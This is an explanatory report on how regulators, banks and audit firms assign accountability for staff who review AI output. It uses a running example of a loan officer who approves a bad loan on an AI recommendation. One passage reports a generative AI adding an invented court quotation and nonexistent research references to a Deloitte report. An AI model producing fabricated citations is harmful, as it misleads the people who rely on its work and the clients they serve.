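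Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, presented the same message in terms of personal accountability in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), a speech that accompanied the publication. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to have clear triggers for escalating problems and senior managers who are personally accountable for AI systems, and to report significant AI failures and near-misses.

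Lawyers disagree about how much this publication helps. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) calls it a clear indication of the FCA's supervisory thinking. Rundle's opinion article, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), argues that the publication reveals little about what the regulator expects, and that AI exposes a gap in senior management accountability.

Rundle's criticism seems fair on assurance. The FCA tells a head of lending that he must understand the scoring system well enough to challenge it. It doesn't tell him whether a monthly report on the model's accuracy is enough, or whether a competent manager would also test how many wrong recommendations his officers catch. The FCA has a good reason not to set a single detection rate, because a test based on all the circumstances cannot produce one answer for a large bank and a three-person broker. But it could still describe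 the kinds of evidence it would expect to see.

### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems. It classes software as high-risk if it evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, or if it is used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet bind lenders.

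Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. The article calls this tendency automation bias, a term that is unusual in legislation.

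Knowing that an AI system can be wrong may not stop staff from following its mistakes. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could fail, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. If a scoring system displayed "this recommendation may be wrong" above every file, the warning might help a bank show that it had taken Article 14 seriously but have little effect on the officer's decisions.

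Article 26 sets more practical duties. Deployers, the firms that use a system, must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. An officer who needs her manager's permission for each override might have the training but lack the authority. The Act does not add a personal penalty for her, because its fines apply to companies such as the supplier and the bank.

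Article 4 covers staff training more generally. When it took effect in February 2025, it required firms to take measures to give staff who work with AI enough knowledge to use it, which the Act calls AI literacy. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would replace this duty with one on governments and the Commission itself to encourage such training. The proposal kept the training requirement in Article 26, which is more important for lenders because it applies to the particular people who oversee a credit system.

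### When a signature does not count as a human decision

Data protection law can treat a decision as automated even when a bank employee formally made it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include cases where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the firm must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

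European data protection authorities hold that a bank cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone sign off on a decision if that person's involvement is only a gesture. They expect the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. On that view, a loan officer's signature alone would be poor evidence of a human decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to an earlier step in lending, the calculation of a credit score. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise neither company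 might have to answer for the automated part, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The judgment concerned an outside agency, so it does not directly settle what happens when a bank calculates its own scores. But it shows that courts may look at how a decision really came about. If a bank refuses 99 per cent of the applicants its system marks "refuse", this suggests that staff draw strongly on the system but doesn't prove it, because the system might be very accurate. The bank would need evidence that its officers considered the files.

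The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this point explicit in UK law. It rewrote the UK version of Article 22 so that a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The café owner would have more reason to use these rules after a refusal than after a wrong approval, even though the officer may have been equally careless in both cases.

### The United States and Asia-Pacific

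The United States has no general equivalent of the British regime for senior managers. Banking regulators can fine or ban individuals for serious misconduct, but most rules on AI-assisted decisions apply to firms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees stockbrokers, and its Rule 3110 requires each firm to supervise its staff and name qualified supervisors for each type of business. In 2024 FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI just as they do to any other technology.

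Federal agencies issued revised guidance on model risk for banks in April 2026. It addresses the risk of loss or bad decisions when a model is wrong or misused, but excludes generative and agentic AI. The guidance could therefore cover a model that predicts whether a café owner will default, but not a language model that writes his credit memo. A bank officer's general duties would cover both the prediction and the memo, and the memo could mislead her just as badly.

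In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published principles for AI under which firms are accountable for the models they buy as well as those they build, and decisions made with AI should meet at least the same ethical standards as human decisions. Since 2021 it has also asked firms, in separate guidelines on individual accountability, to identify the senior managers responsible for their main functions.

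Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission defines the reviewer's task in more detail. In November 2024 it told licensed firms to treat investment advice and research from generative AI as high-risk, and to have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. A Hong Kong analyst who forwards an AI's research note unread has skipped a specific required step, whereas a British analyst who did the same might have to argue about what reasonable care required.

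Australia's Financial Accountability Regime is closer to the British model. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Accountable executives must act with due skill, care and diligence and take reasonable steps to prevent certain breaches by their firm. Those who don't can lose deferred pay or their right to hold such a position.

In 2025, India's securities regulator introduced rules that make a securities intermediary solely responsible for the AI output it relies on, whether it designed the tool or bought it. This protects investors from disputes between a broker and its software supplier. The rules do not determine how blame should be divided within the broker.

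### What regulators expect from a human check

The AI Act and the Hong Kong rules make the reviewer an important safeguard. The British regulators also want human oversight but are more doubtful about how much it achieves. Lewis Silkin reports the FCA's warning that adding a human review does not automatically reduce risk. The review can become a box-ticking exercise and give the firm false comfort while problems in the model or its governance remain.

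The case for requiring a check is strongest where the reviewer can compare the AI's output with a source, for example by checking a research note against the company's accounts. A rule requiring this comparison is also easy to enforce. The case is weaker for predictions such as credit scores.

The emissions-report experiment also supports the British view. Its participants missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules, and naming one of them as the official reviewer would not have given that person the knowledge. Mondaq reports that the FCA says firms should not rely too heavily on a person to prevent poor outcomes, and should consider changing the model or how they use it. For instance, if officers often have to correct inflated incomes, the bank could have the system read the bank statements before making a recommendation.

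*The Mills Review and financial crime*, by the consultancy Baringa, says that the Mills Review considers a human in the loop insufficient. It says firms need to define what the person must review, what information she receives, when she must intervene, and how she records a challenge and escalates a problem. If the café owner's bank had done this, the officer's instructions might have told her to compare stated income with six months of payments and to stop if they differed by more than 10 per cent.

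Regulators differ in emphasis, but all of them hold the firm accountable, and even those that doubt human review want it to be meaningful. They disagree mainly on what a firm should do when reviewers miss errors. Regulators that rely on human review will look for a better reviewer or a second one, while those that distrust it will look first at the system that produced the errors. There is a practical reason to start with the system, because a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may also trust it too much.

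### Do personal regimes change conduct?

In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation of the British regime, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator about rules they had spent years and a good deal of money putting in place. The survey recorded their impressions and did not measure errors before and after the change.

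A stronger test might compare firms that joined the regime at different times. Banks joined in March 2016, insurers in December 2018, and most other financial firms in December 2019. If the regime reduced some kind of misconduct, that misconduct should have fallen first in banks. The comparison would still be difficult, because banks and insurers do different work and faced many other rule changes in those years.

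In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), the economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran used a natural experiment to study New England banks from 1867 to 1880, when bank managers' personal wealth was at risk if their bank failed. New marriage laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law changed. Bankers who married after the change therefore had less family wealth to lose. Their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to break lending rules, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873.

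This is good evidence that personal liability can affect how bankers behave, because it compares actual banks and the difference in liability came from the law. However, it concerns managers who chose how much risk their bank should take and presumably knew they were lending more aggressively. The loan officer made no such choice, because she never noticed the gap between the café owner's two income figures. The threat of a penalty could prevent an error like hers only if it made her check the figures.

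The case of TSB, a British bank, is closer to a failure to check. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, which failed, affecting all of its branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers. Before the move, TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had received written confirmation of readiness from the supplier, SABIS, which belonged to the same banking group. The PRA concluded that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly, and had not obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. It fined him £81,620 in April 2023, four months after it and the FCA had fined TSB £48.65 million.

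Abarca's mistake resembles trusting an AI recommendation without examining the evidence behind it, although AI did not cause the TSB failure. Many firms could face a similar question about AI they have bought. In the Bank of England and FCA survey, 81 per cent of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts for the third-party systems they considered highly material, according to Legal 500, though they may also have done their own tests. A senior manager who had only the vendor's word would have a weak case under the reasonable steps test.

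The fine shows that the regulator can hold an individual accountable for inadequate checking, but it came five years after the platform failed and is not evidence that other executives began to check more carefully.

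## What do financial firms teach and require of their staff?

The AI training that large banks describe in public mostly teaches staff to write better instructions for AI tools and covers little about catching the tools' mistakes. The banks' codes of conduct include general statements that employees are answerable for their decisions. Firms can add sign-offs, logs and extra approvals, but these only help if staff have time to check the AI's work, and a firm that bought AI to save time may not give them that time. Most public information about these practices comes from the firms themselves.

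### Courses in prompting

Citi has one of the largest programmes. Paoli (2025), in *Citi begins retraining 175,000 employees in working with AI*, reports that the bank announced a compulsory course in a memo to about three quarters of its workforce. The course teaches prompting, which means writing instructions for a generative AI tool. It adapts to each employee's knowledge, so experts can finish in under 10 minutes and beginners in about 30. Citi told Banking Dive that everyone with access to its AI tools, roughly 180,000 people, must take the course, but that it only encourages them to use the tools in their daily work.

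Jane Fraser, Citi's chief executive, made the course mandatory partly because she thinks this helps remove "the myths of intimidation", according to Fortune (2026). That addresses algorithm aversion, but it does less for staff who already accept too much of what the AI produces, and might even encourage them to accept more.

JPMorgan Chase has trained all new employees in prompting and AI tools since 2024. Mary Erdoes, who runs the bank's asset and wealth management business, said this would get them "ready for the AI of the future", according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan*. Paoli reports that Bank of America has voluntary and required training modules, and that Wells Fargo put 4,000 employees through a Stanford programme on human-centred AI.

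Better prompts can make checking easier. If the loan officer asks an AI tool to summarise the café owner's file, she may get a smooth paragraph that repeats the £4,000 monthly income on his form. If she asks it to compare that figure with the payments into his account and cite a page for each number, the answer may show the £1,400 gap, and she can look up the pages. But she doesn't write prompts for the scoring system that recommends "approve", so she needs to know which documents to check its recommendation against. Citi's public description of its course doesn't mention exercises in finding mistakes, though the course may include some, and the bank offers further AI training.

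Firms also publish figures on how much their staff use AI. According to Citi's memo, staff entered more than 6.5 million prompts in roughly the first nine months of 2025. That is about 37 for each of 175,000 people, or roughly one a week, which may explain why the bank wanted to encourage use. Bank of America reported in April 2025 that more than 90 per cent of its 213,000 staff used AI tools. Neither figure measures whether staff check what the tools produce before accepting it.

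A completion figure shows only that people finished a course. Gary Lamach of ELB Learning, which sells training to companies, told Paoli that too many organisations treat AI "as a box to check" by running a one-off course and calling it transformation. He has a commercial interest in longer programmes, but a ten-minute module leaves little time for practice on real files.

### Cheating in a test about AI

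A test should be better evidence of learning than a completion figure, if staff answer the questions themselves. In July 2025 a partner at KPMG Australia, one of the country's four largest accounting firms, took a mandatory course on AI. The partner downloaded a reference manual, as the course materials recommended, then uploaded it to an AI tool for help in answering a test question. KPMG's software detected this in August. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that the firm made the partner retake the test and fined them A$10,000.

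*KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat* (AI Incident Database, 2026), a copy of an Australian Financial Review report, describes KPMG's rules for staff tests. The tests are open-book, so staff may consult the training materials, but they may not upload them to an AI tool. KPMG began monitoring for AI use in 2024 and immediately found breaches. It then ran an education campaign and introduced software to block AI during tests, but still caught 28 people between July 2025 and February 2026. All except the partner were managers or more junior staff.

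KPMG monitors over 20,000 tests a year. If staff take them at an even rate through the year, it caught about one cheat for every 450 tests. The true rate of cheating could be much higher, since software on a work computer would probably miss someone who photographed the question with a personal phone.

Staff at audit firms were cheating before these tools existed. KPMG Australia paid a A$615,000 fine in 2021 after more than 1,100 of its people shared answers to tests of professional skill and integrity, according to Hindustan Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined $7,000 for using AI to cheat*. Thomson Reuters reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Ernst & Young $100 million in 2022 over cheating in ethics exams for accountants. City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training* reports that a US regulator fined the Dutch arms of Deloitte, PwC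 and EY a total of $8.5 million in June 2025 for "widespread exam misconduct".

These cases suggest that many professionals see internal tests as a chore, and that AI has made it easier to cheat on them alone. They weaken any claim that a high pass rate shows staff have learned to check AI. They don't show that the people who cheated would also be careless with clients' accounts. It is also unclear whether the KPMG partner over-relied on the AI, because the partner may have compared its answer with the manual. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a large professional body, decided in December 2025 that it could no longer police remote exams and would make students sit them in person. A bank could also supervise its tests in person, but the cost would be hard to justify for a ten-minute course.

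### Clauses that make staff answerable

Under an "own the output" clause, whatever employees sign or send counts as their own work, even if an AI drafted it. Banks already had broader rules of this kind. JPMorgan Chase's *Code of Conduct* (July 2022) tells employees, "You are in charge of your decisions." Compliance is a condition of employment, and the bank can dismiss those who break the code. This edition came out a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the sentence appears in a passage about refusing to do anything unethical or illegal. It would cover a loan officer who relied on a scoring system, but it doesn't specify how much checking the bank expects of her.

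Bank of America's *2025 Code of Conduct* (2025) urges staff to decide as if their own reputation were at stake, and to make sure they have the relevant facts. It lists five questions, including whether the decision is legal, whether it follows the bank's policies and whether the employee would be comfortable seeing it in the news. Anyone who answers "no" or "I'm not sure" to any of them should stop and ask for guidance.

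These questions work for an employee who already has doubts. The officer who approved the café owner's loan had none, so she could have answered "yes" to all five and signed. The advice about relevant facts would have helped her more, but only if she had realised that the AI's recommendation left some out.

Rules specific to AI often concern the tools staff use. In one revision of its code, Bank of America clarified what staff may do with unapproved applications, such as AI chatbots. The rule protects confidential data, but an officer who uses only approved software can still accept a wrong recommendation from it.

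Other AI policies are commitments by the bank as a whole. NatWest Group has an AI and data ethics code that covers lending decisions, and calls it "in effect, a statement of our intent". Hang Seng Bank in Hong Kong promises in its principles that there will be clear accountability for its AI systems, with tests before and after launch. That would help a customer find out who is answerable for a faulty model, but the principles don't cover what the person reviewing the model's output must do. In July 2026, when discussing an AI assistant for its employees, Bank of America (2026) said the bank's strategy ensures "human oversight, transparency, and accountability for all outcomes", but did not say which human would be accountable for which outcome.

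C. S. Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, said in November 2026 that AI could recommend or take actions but that the board must keep ultimate responsibility for the institution's decisions, according to Business Standard's *AI errors could pose cascading risks to financial institutions*. Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank told American Banker that the danger was managers "outsourcing judgement they are accountable for".

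### Sign-offs, written reasons and logs

An attestation is a formal statement that someone has done something. Bank of America's employees must complete training on its code of conduct and acknowledge it every year. An annual attestation like this makes it hard for an employee to claim later that she didn't know the rules, but it doesn't cover her decisions on particular loans. A sign-off on each loan does, and it covers more if it states what she checked. Signing "I approve this loan" commits her to the decision, and adding "I have compared stated income with the bank statements" also commits her to how she reached it. She can sign either statement without doing the work, but the more specific one at least reminds her what to check.

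Writing a reason takes more effort than ticking a box. If a bank requires a reason only for overrides, agreeing with the AI is quicker, but requiring one for either decision removes that difference. The type of answer required also affects whether the officer checks the file. She can choose "meets affordability criteria" from a menu without opening it, but to enter the average monthly income shown in the bank statements, she has to find the figure. The screen then shows £2,600 beside the £4,000 from the form, though this check fails if the AI is allowed to fill in the figure for her.

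A decision log records what the system recommended, what the reviewer did and when. Setty listed audit trails among the controls that banks need as they introduce autonomous systems, along with clear permissions, transaction limits and ways for people to intervene. In the United States, Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) advises banks that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight was effective. Records of interventions are important because a log with 10,000 approvals and no changes might come from an excellent system or from staff who had stopped checking its recommendations.

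### Second approval

A second-approval rule requires another person to approve any case above a set limit before it goes ahead. Banks used such limits long before AI, because they add little work when large cases are rare. But small cases can add up. If the limit is £50,000, an officer can approve fifty bad loans of £20,000 each, a total of £1 million, without anyone else seeing any of them.

A limit can depend on more than size. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that human judgement should go where it changes the outcome. He would consider the effect on the customer, the value at risk, how easily the bank can reverse the action, and how uncertain the case is. A suspected fraud or a refused loan might therefore need a person, while assembling documents might not. His company sells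 technology to banks and gains if they automate more. But the café owner's loan shows why uncertainty should be considered. A size limit let the loan through, and a rule that sent files with conflicting income figures to a second person would have caught it.

### One loan through the whole chain

Suppose the café owner's bank has all these measures, and the officer handles his file just as she did before.

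| Step | What happens | What the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The system scores the application and recommends "approve" | The model version, the score, the time and the inputs, including an income of £4,000 |
| Review | The officer looks at the application form only | A list of documents she opened, if the software records this |
| Reason | She picks "meets affordability criteria" from a menu | The reason she picked |
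| Attestation | She ticks "I have reviewed the supporting documents" | Her name, the time and the statement she accepted |
| Second approval | The loan is below the £50,000 limit, so nobody else looks | A note that no second approval was necessary |
| Monthly figures | The loan counts towards her target | One more completed file |

Two months later the café owner misses a payment, and the head of credit opens the record and finds every field complete. If the software did not record which documents the officer opened, the file looks the same as one from a colleague who read them all. He can find the mistake only by comparing the form with the bank statements, as the officer should have done.

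If the software did record it, he can see that she never opened the statements, so her attestation was false. A false attestation is much easier to prove in a disciplinary hearing than poor judgement. The record made her more accountable, but it didn't stop the loan. To do that, the bank would have had to act on the information at the time, for example by keeping the "approve" button inactive until she had opened the statements. Even then, she could have opened them without reading them.

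### Appraisal, pay and discipline

Firms can reward or penalise staff for how they use AI, and some of these incentives encourage more use. According to Hindustan Times, KPMG partners can expect their 2026 performance reviews to assess how well they use AI tools. Using them well could include knowing when to reject an answer, but a firm can measure how often a partner uses a tool far more easily than how well.

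KPMG fined the partner for breaking a rule about tests, and HRD's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* explains that the firm takes the money from the partner's future income. HRD also describes a case at Deloitte Australia that is closer to a failure to check AI output. Deloitte used generative AI to help write an A$440,000 report for a government department, and the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to research papers that did not exist. Deloitte corrected the report and refunded part of the fee, and the partner responsible was reportedly leaving the firm amid disciplinary action.

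In both cases the misconduct was easy to prove once discovered. The KPMG partner's upload left a trace on the firm's systems, and anyone who searched for the papers Deloitte cited could see they did not exist. A loan officer who signs a file without reading it usually leaves no such evidence, particularly if the borrower repays. Firms may therefore rarely discipline staff for accepting a wrong answer from an approved tool, even if they discipline staff fairly often for using an unapproved one.

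### Targets and promised savings

Time pressure can make required checks impossible. If a proper review of a loan file takes 12 minutes, an officer can complete 37 in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If her bank expects her to complete 60 with AI, she can review 33 properly and spend two minutes on each of the other 27. The bank's policy still requires her to review every file, and she marks all 60 as reviewed.

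Citi's memo said AI was reducing hours of work to minutes. Much of that gain may be real, since software can summarise a long document faster than anyone can read it. But Patrick Hall told American Banker that firms are under commercial pressure to say an AI agent "works great" and to leave out the hours people spent checking its output.

Human oversight can be the largest cost of running an AI system. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that it made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, against 20 to 25 per cent for the AI's computing. On those figures, halving spending on oversight would cut these costs by more than a third, while halving spending on computing would cut them by about an eighth at most. This is only one customer-service system, and credit review may cost more or less to oversee, but the example shows why a manager looking for savings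 would start with oversight. Hall expects companies to reduce the number of people in the loop over time for this reason.

Staff may also worry about their own jobs. Fortune reports that Fraser has publicly said AI will eliminate some jobs and create others. An officer who hears this might check more carefully to show that the bank still needs her. She might just as easily rush if her manager ranks officers by the number of files they complete. What the bank measures probably affects her more than its code of conduct does.

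### What anyone outside has checked

The information about the content and length of Citi's course, Bank of America's use of AI and its promise of human oversight comes from the banks themselves. Journalists confirmed with Citi that the course exists and is mainly about prompting, but they did not take it or test the people who had. A published code of conduct is stronger evidence because anyone can read the rule, but it doesn't show how often the bank enforces it.

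The audit firms' exam scandals are better documented, since regulators investigated them and imposed fines, but even in Australia the public learned about the AI cases indirectly. A newspaper reported in December 2025 that junior staff at KPMG had used AI to collude in training. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the corporate regulator, then contacted the firm and learned that a partner was involved. KPMG says it told the regulator voluntarily, but the regulator told a senator that KPMG had filed no report before the article appeared. Australian audit firms have no duty to report such cases, because the rules leave it to individuals to report themselves to their professional body. The partner did so, and KPMG said it would start checking that others did too.

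KPMG also promised to publish the number of AI cheating cases with its annual results. Those results came out in August 2026, after a separate scandal over confidential client information had led to a change of leadership. The Business Times' *‘Our own failings’* covers the firm's revenue and job cuts but gives no number for AI cheating, though KPMG may have published one elsewhere.

Bank examiners can see more than journalists can. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing generative AI and AI agents. Crowell & Moring stress that it creates no new requirements. An examiner who asks for approval and intervention records could find that a bank's reviewers almost never change anything, and ask why. But US bank examinations are confidential, so customers and other banks would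 not normally learn the answer.

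## Why should accountability change how people use AI advice?

There are two main reasons to expect accountability to make reviewers more careful. Psychologists have found that people who expect to justify a judgement sometimes think harder about it. Economists reason that checking takes effort, and that people will put in more of it when they have more to lose from mistakes. Both arguments hold only under certain conditions, which an ordinary bank may not meet.

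### How people think when they expect to explain themselves

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition fees. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about the other person's views, while the rest knew that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the rest wrote them down afterwards.

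The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A one-sided answer scored 1 and an answer that recognised two sides scored 3. People who also worked out how the considerations fitted together scored higher.

| Whom participants expected to answer to | Wrote thoughts first | Took a position first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
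| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability clearly raised the score only when participants did not know the other person's views and had not yet taken a position. After they had taken one, accountability made their thinking simpler, because they looked for reasons why they were right. Participants who wrote their thoughts first and knew the other person's politics tended to shift their own views towards that person's. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged 5.49 before meeting a liberal and 4.37 before meeting a conservative, compared with 4.80 when they answered to nobody.

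The improvement of about half a point on a seven-point scale was in complexity rather than accuracy. Nobody can mark an opinion on capital punishment right or wrong. A loan officer could write a thoughtful note about a café's prospects and still overlook the owner's real income.

### Four conditions

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments on accountability and found that it could reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Careful, self-critical thinking was most likely when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would be accountable, did not know what their audience thought, expected questions about how they decided, and believed the audience was well informed and entitled to ask. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that it takes patience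 to design one that does.

The timing condition requires more than knowing in advance that one will have to justify a decision. Everyone in the 1989 experiment who had to justify a position knew this before taking it, yet those who took it first and did their thinking afterwards still became defensive. The loan officer also knows from her bank's code of conduct that she is answerable, but if the software asks her to click "approve" and then give a reason, she may simply defend what she has already decided. Requiring the income figure from the bank statements first would make her think before she commits herself. The experiment does not show whether seeing the AI's "approve" at the top of the screen already commits her to some extent, because its participants received no advice.

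People can't simply tell their audience what it wants to hear if they don't know its views. If a loan officer knows that the head of credit wants more loans approved, she can please him without studying the file. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy among staff of real advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than what was most accurate.

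Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, objects that people at work usually know their audience. This is a serious problem for any bank hoping to copy the laboratory result, since the officer has probably worked for the head of credit for years. The head of credit could still make his reaction harder to predict by asking about a random sample of her decisions, with as many acceptances as overrides, and by not revealing his view of each file beforehand.

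Several experiments support judging people on their process rather than on outcomes. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) report in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that people who expected to be asked how they decided searched for information more thoroughly and gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70 per cent likely happened closer to 70 per cent of the time. Researchers have suggested two explanations. People judged on outcomes may become too anxious to think flexibly, because bad luck can get them into trouble. They also learn only that they must be accurate, not how to be.

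Process accountability did not always work better than outcome accountability. Patil and colleagues cite work by Langhe and others in which outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required judging a pattern as a whole. Comparing two incomes is an analytical task, while judging whether a new café will survive on its street may be closer to the second kind.

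Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results apply to companies. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what their questioner considered a good procedure, so they had to find one that would stand up to any objection. A bank normally has a written procedure, and an officer who knows that the head of credit will look for five completed fields can satisfy him by completing them, even if the procedure is bad. A bank that wants the laboratory effect might therefore ask the officer, "How did you satisfy yourself that the customer could afford this?", without specifying what a good answer must include.

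An informed audience matters because an uninformed one will accept a poor explanation. A head of credit who never opens bank statements himself may be satisfied with "the system scored the borrower well", but not if he has the statements in front of him. The audience also needs a legitimate reason to ask. An officer would normally accept questions from the head of credit, but might resent them from a sales manager who wants his own client's loan approved.

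How a firm asks staff to explain their decisions may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to explain how they reached a conclusion with telling them they will have to. They warn that people react badly to controls that portray them as lazy or incompetent. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, add that the audience for an explanation can be senior or equal in rank, and collaborative or adversarial. Researchers have not tested most of these combinations, so a bank that sets up a review meeting is partly guessing how it will affect staff.

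### Which errors more thought could prevent

*Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* also notes that, in earlier research, accountability reduced bias only when the bias came from people failing to use all the relevant information or to pay attention to how they were deciding. The loan officer made this kind of mistake. She had both income figures and could have understood them, so more attention would probably have been enough. It would have helped less in the emissions experiment, where many participants seemed not to know the reporting rules.

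The wider evidence is mixed. Hall (2015) reviews research linking accountability to benefits such as job satisfaction, but also to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither process nor outcome accountability significantly improved people's moral judgements, and states that there is still no convincing theory of how accountability reduces bias. Judging moral questions is very different from reviewing credit files, but the result is a reason to doubt that accountability improves thinking in general.

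### Treating the machine as a colleague

People often do less when they share a duty with others, because each feels less responsible for the result. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It could also happen when a bank officer reviews a file with AI, if she treats the AI as a colleague who has already looked at it. She would then feel that she is giving a second opinion, although hers is the only human opinion under her bank's rules.

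*Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that AI advice can weaken people's sense that they made a decision themselves. If a school does not decide who checks the output, a teacher can think "the model suggested it" and feel less accountable for the result. Setting clear expectations for review before the decision is final should restore that feeling of accountability. This is an argument about how teachers probably think, and the paper does not test it on people who review AI output.

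The best hint so far that diffusion of responsibility makes people check less comes from Skitka's flight study, where students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. But a reviewer may also reasonably check less because the system is usually right. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep the system's accuracy the same and change only who answers for the result. If people checked more when they alone had to answer, diffusion would be the better explanation.

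A bank could reduce diffusion of responsibility by telling the officer exactly which part of the work the system has not done. If she is told that the system has not read the bank statements, she knows that nobody else will check them, which she would not learn from a reminder that she remains responsible for the decision.

### The cost of checking

Reading a file carefully is tiring, and people tend to avoid mentally demanding work. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) explain in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that many economic accounts treat mental effort as a cost, although researchers still do not know exactly why it feels like one.

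Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, use this idea to show how a fully rational person could over-rely on AI. In their model, a reviewer either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. The model has five quantities:

- P_AI is the chance that the AI is right.
- P_H is the chance that the reviewer is right if she works out the answer herself.
- λ (lambda) is the effort of doing so.
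- γ (gamma) is her reward for a right decision.
- β (beta) is her penalty for a wrong one.

If she accepts the AI's answer, she gains γ when it is right and loses β when it is wrong. On average she gets:

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β = P_AI × (γ + β) − β

If she works it out herself, her own accuracy replaces the AI's and she also pays for the effort:

P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

She accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second. The −β appears in both and cancels out. Dividing what remains by γ + β gives the rule:

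P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If checking took no effort, an employee would accept only an AI at least as accurate as herself. The effort of checking lowers the accuracy she requires, especially when checking is hard and she has little at stake in the answer. She may know exactly how accurate she and the AI are and still rely on a less accurate AI, because the improvement from checking isn't worth the effort to her.

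An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the loan officer is right 95 per cent of the time when she reads the whole file. A right decision earns her 10 points, and the effort of reading the file takes away 5.

| What a wrong decision costs her | Lowest AI accuracy she accepts |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 70% |
| 90 points | 90% |
| 90 points, but the bank traces only one error in ten | about 69% |
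| 10 points after agreeing with the AI, 30 after an override | 65% |

In the top row the bar is 0.95 − 5/20, or 70 per cent, so she would sign whatever a system recommended even if it was wrong three times in ten and she could do far better herself. In its simplest form, the economic case for accountability is that a penalty raises this bar. A penalty of 90 raises it to 0.95 − 5/100, or 90 per cent.

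If the bank traces only one error in ten, the penalty of 90 averages 9 points per error, and the bar falls back to 0.95 − 5/19, or about 69 per cent. A severe penalty that she seldom faces therefore has about the same effect as a mild one that she always faces. Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that she gets no reward for untraced errors, whereas a bank that pays her for completed files rewards those too. She then loses 90 points for one error in ten and gains 10 for each of the other nine, so a wrong decision averages zero. Being right is worth only 10 points more than being wrong, and the bar drops to 45 per cent.

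The last row covers a bank that blames people more for departing from the system than for following it. The calculation assumes, for simplicity, that every mistake the officer makes on her own is an override. Working out the answer herself then gives her an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 − 5 = 3 points. Accepting the AI's answer gives her at least as much if the AI is right at least 65 per cent of the time. The added penalty makes her less likely to check, which is one way accountability can lead to defensive decisions.

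### What a penalty cannot do

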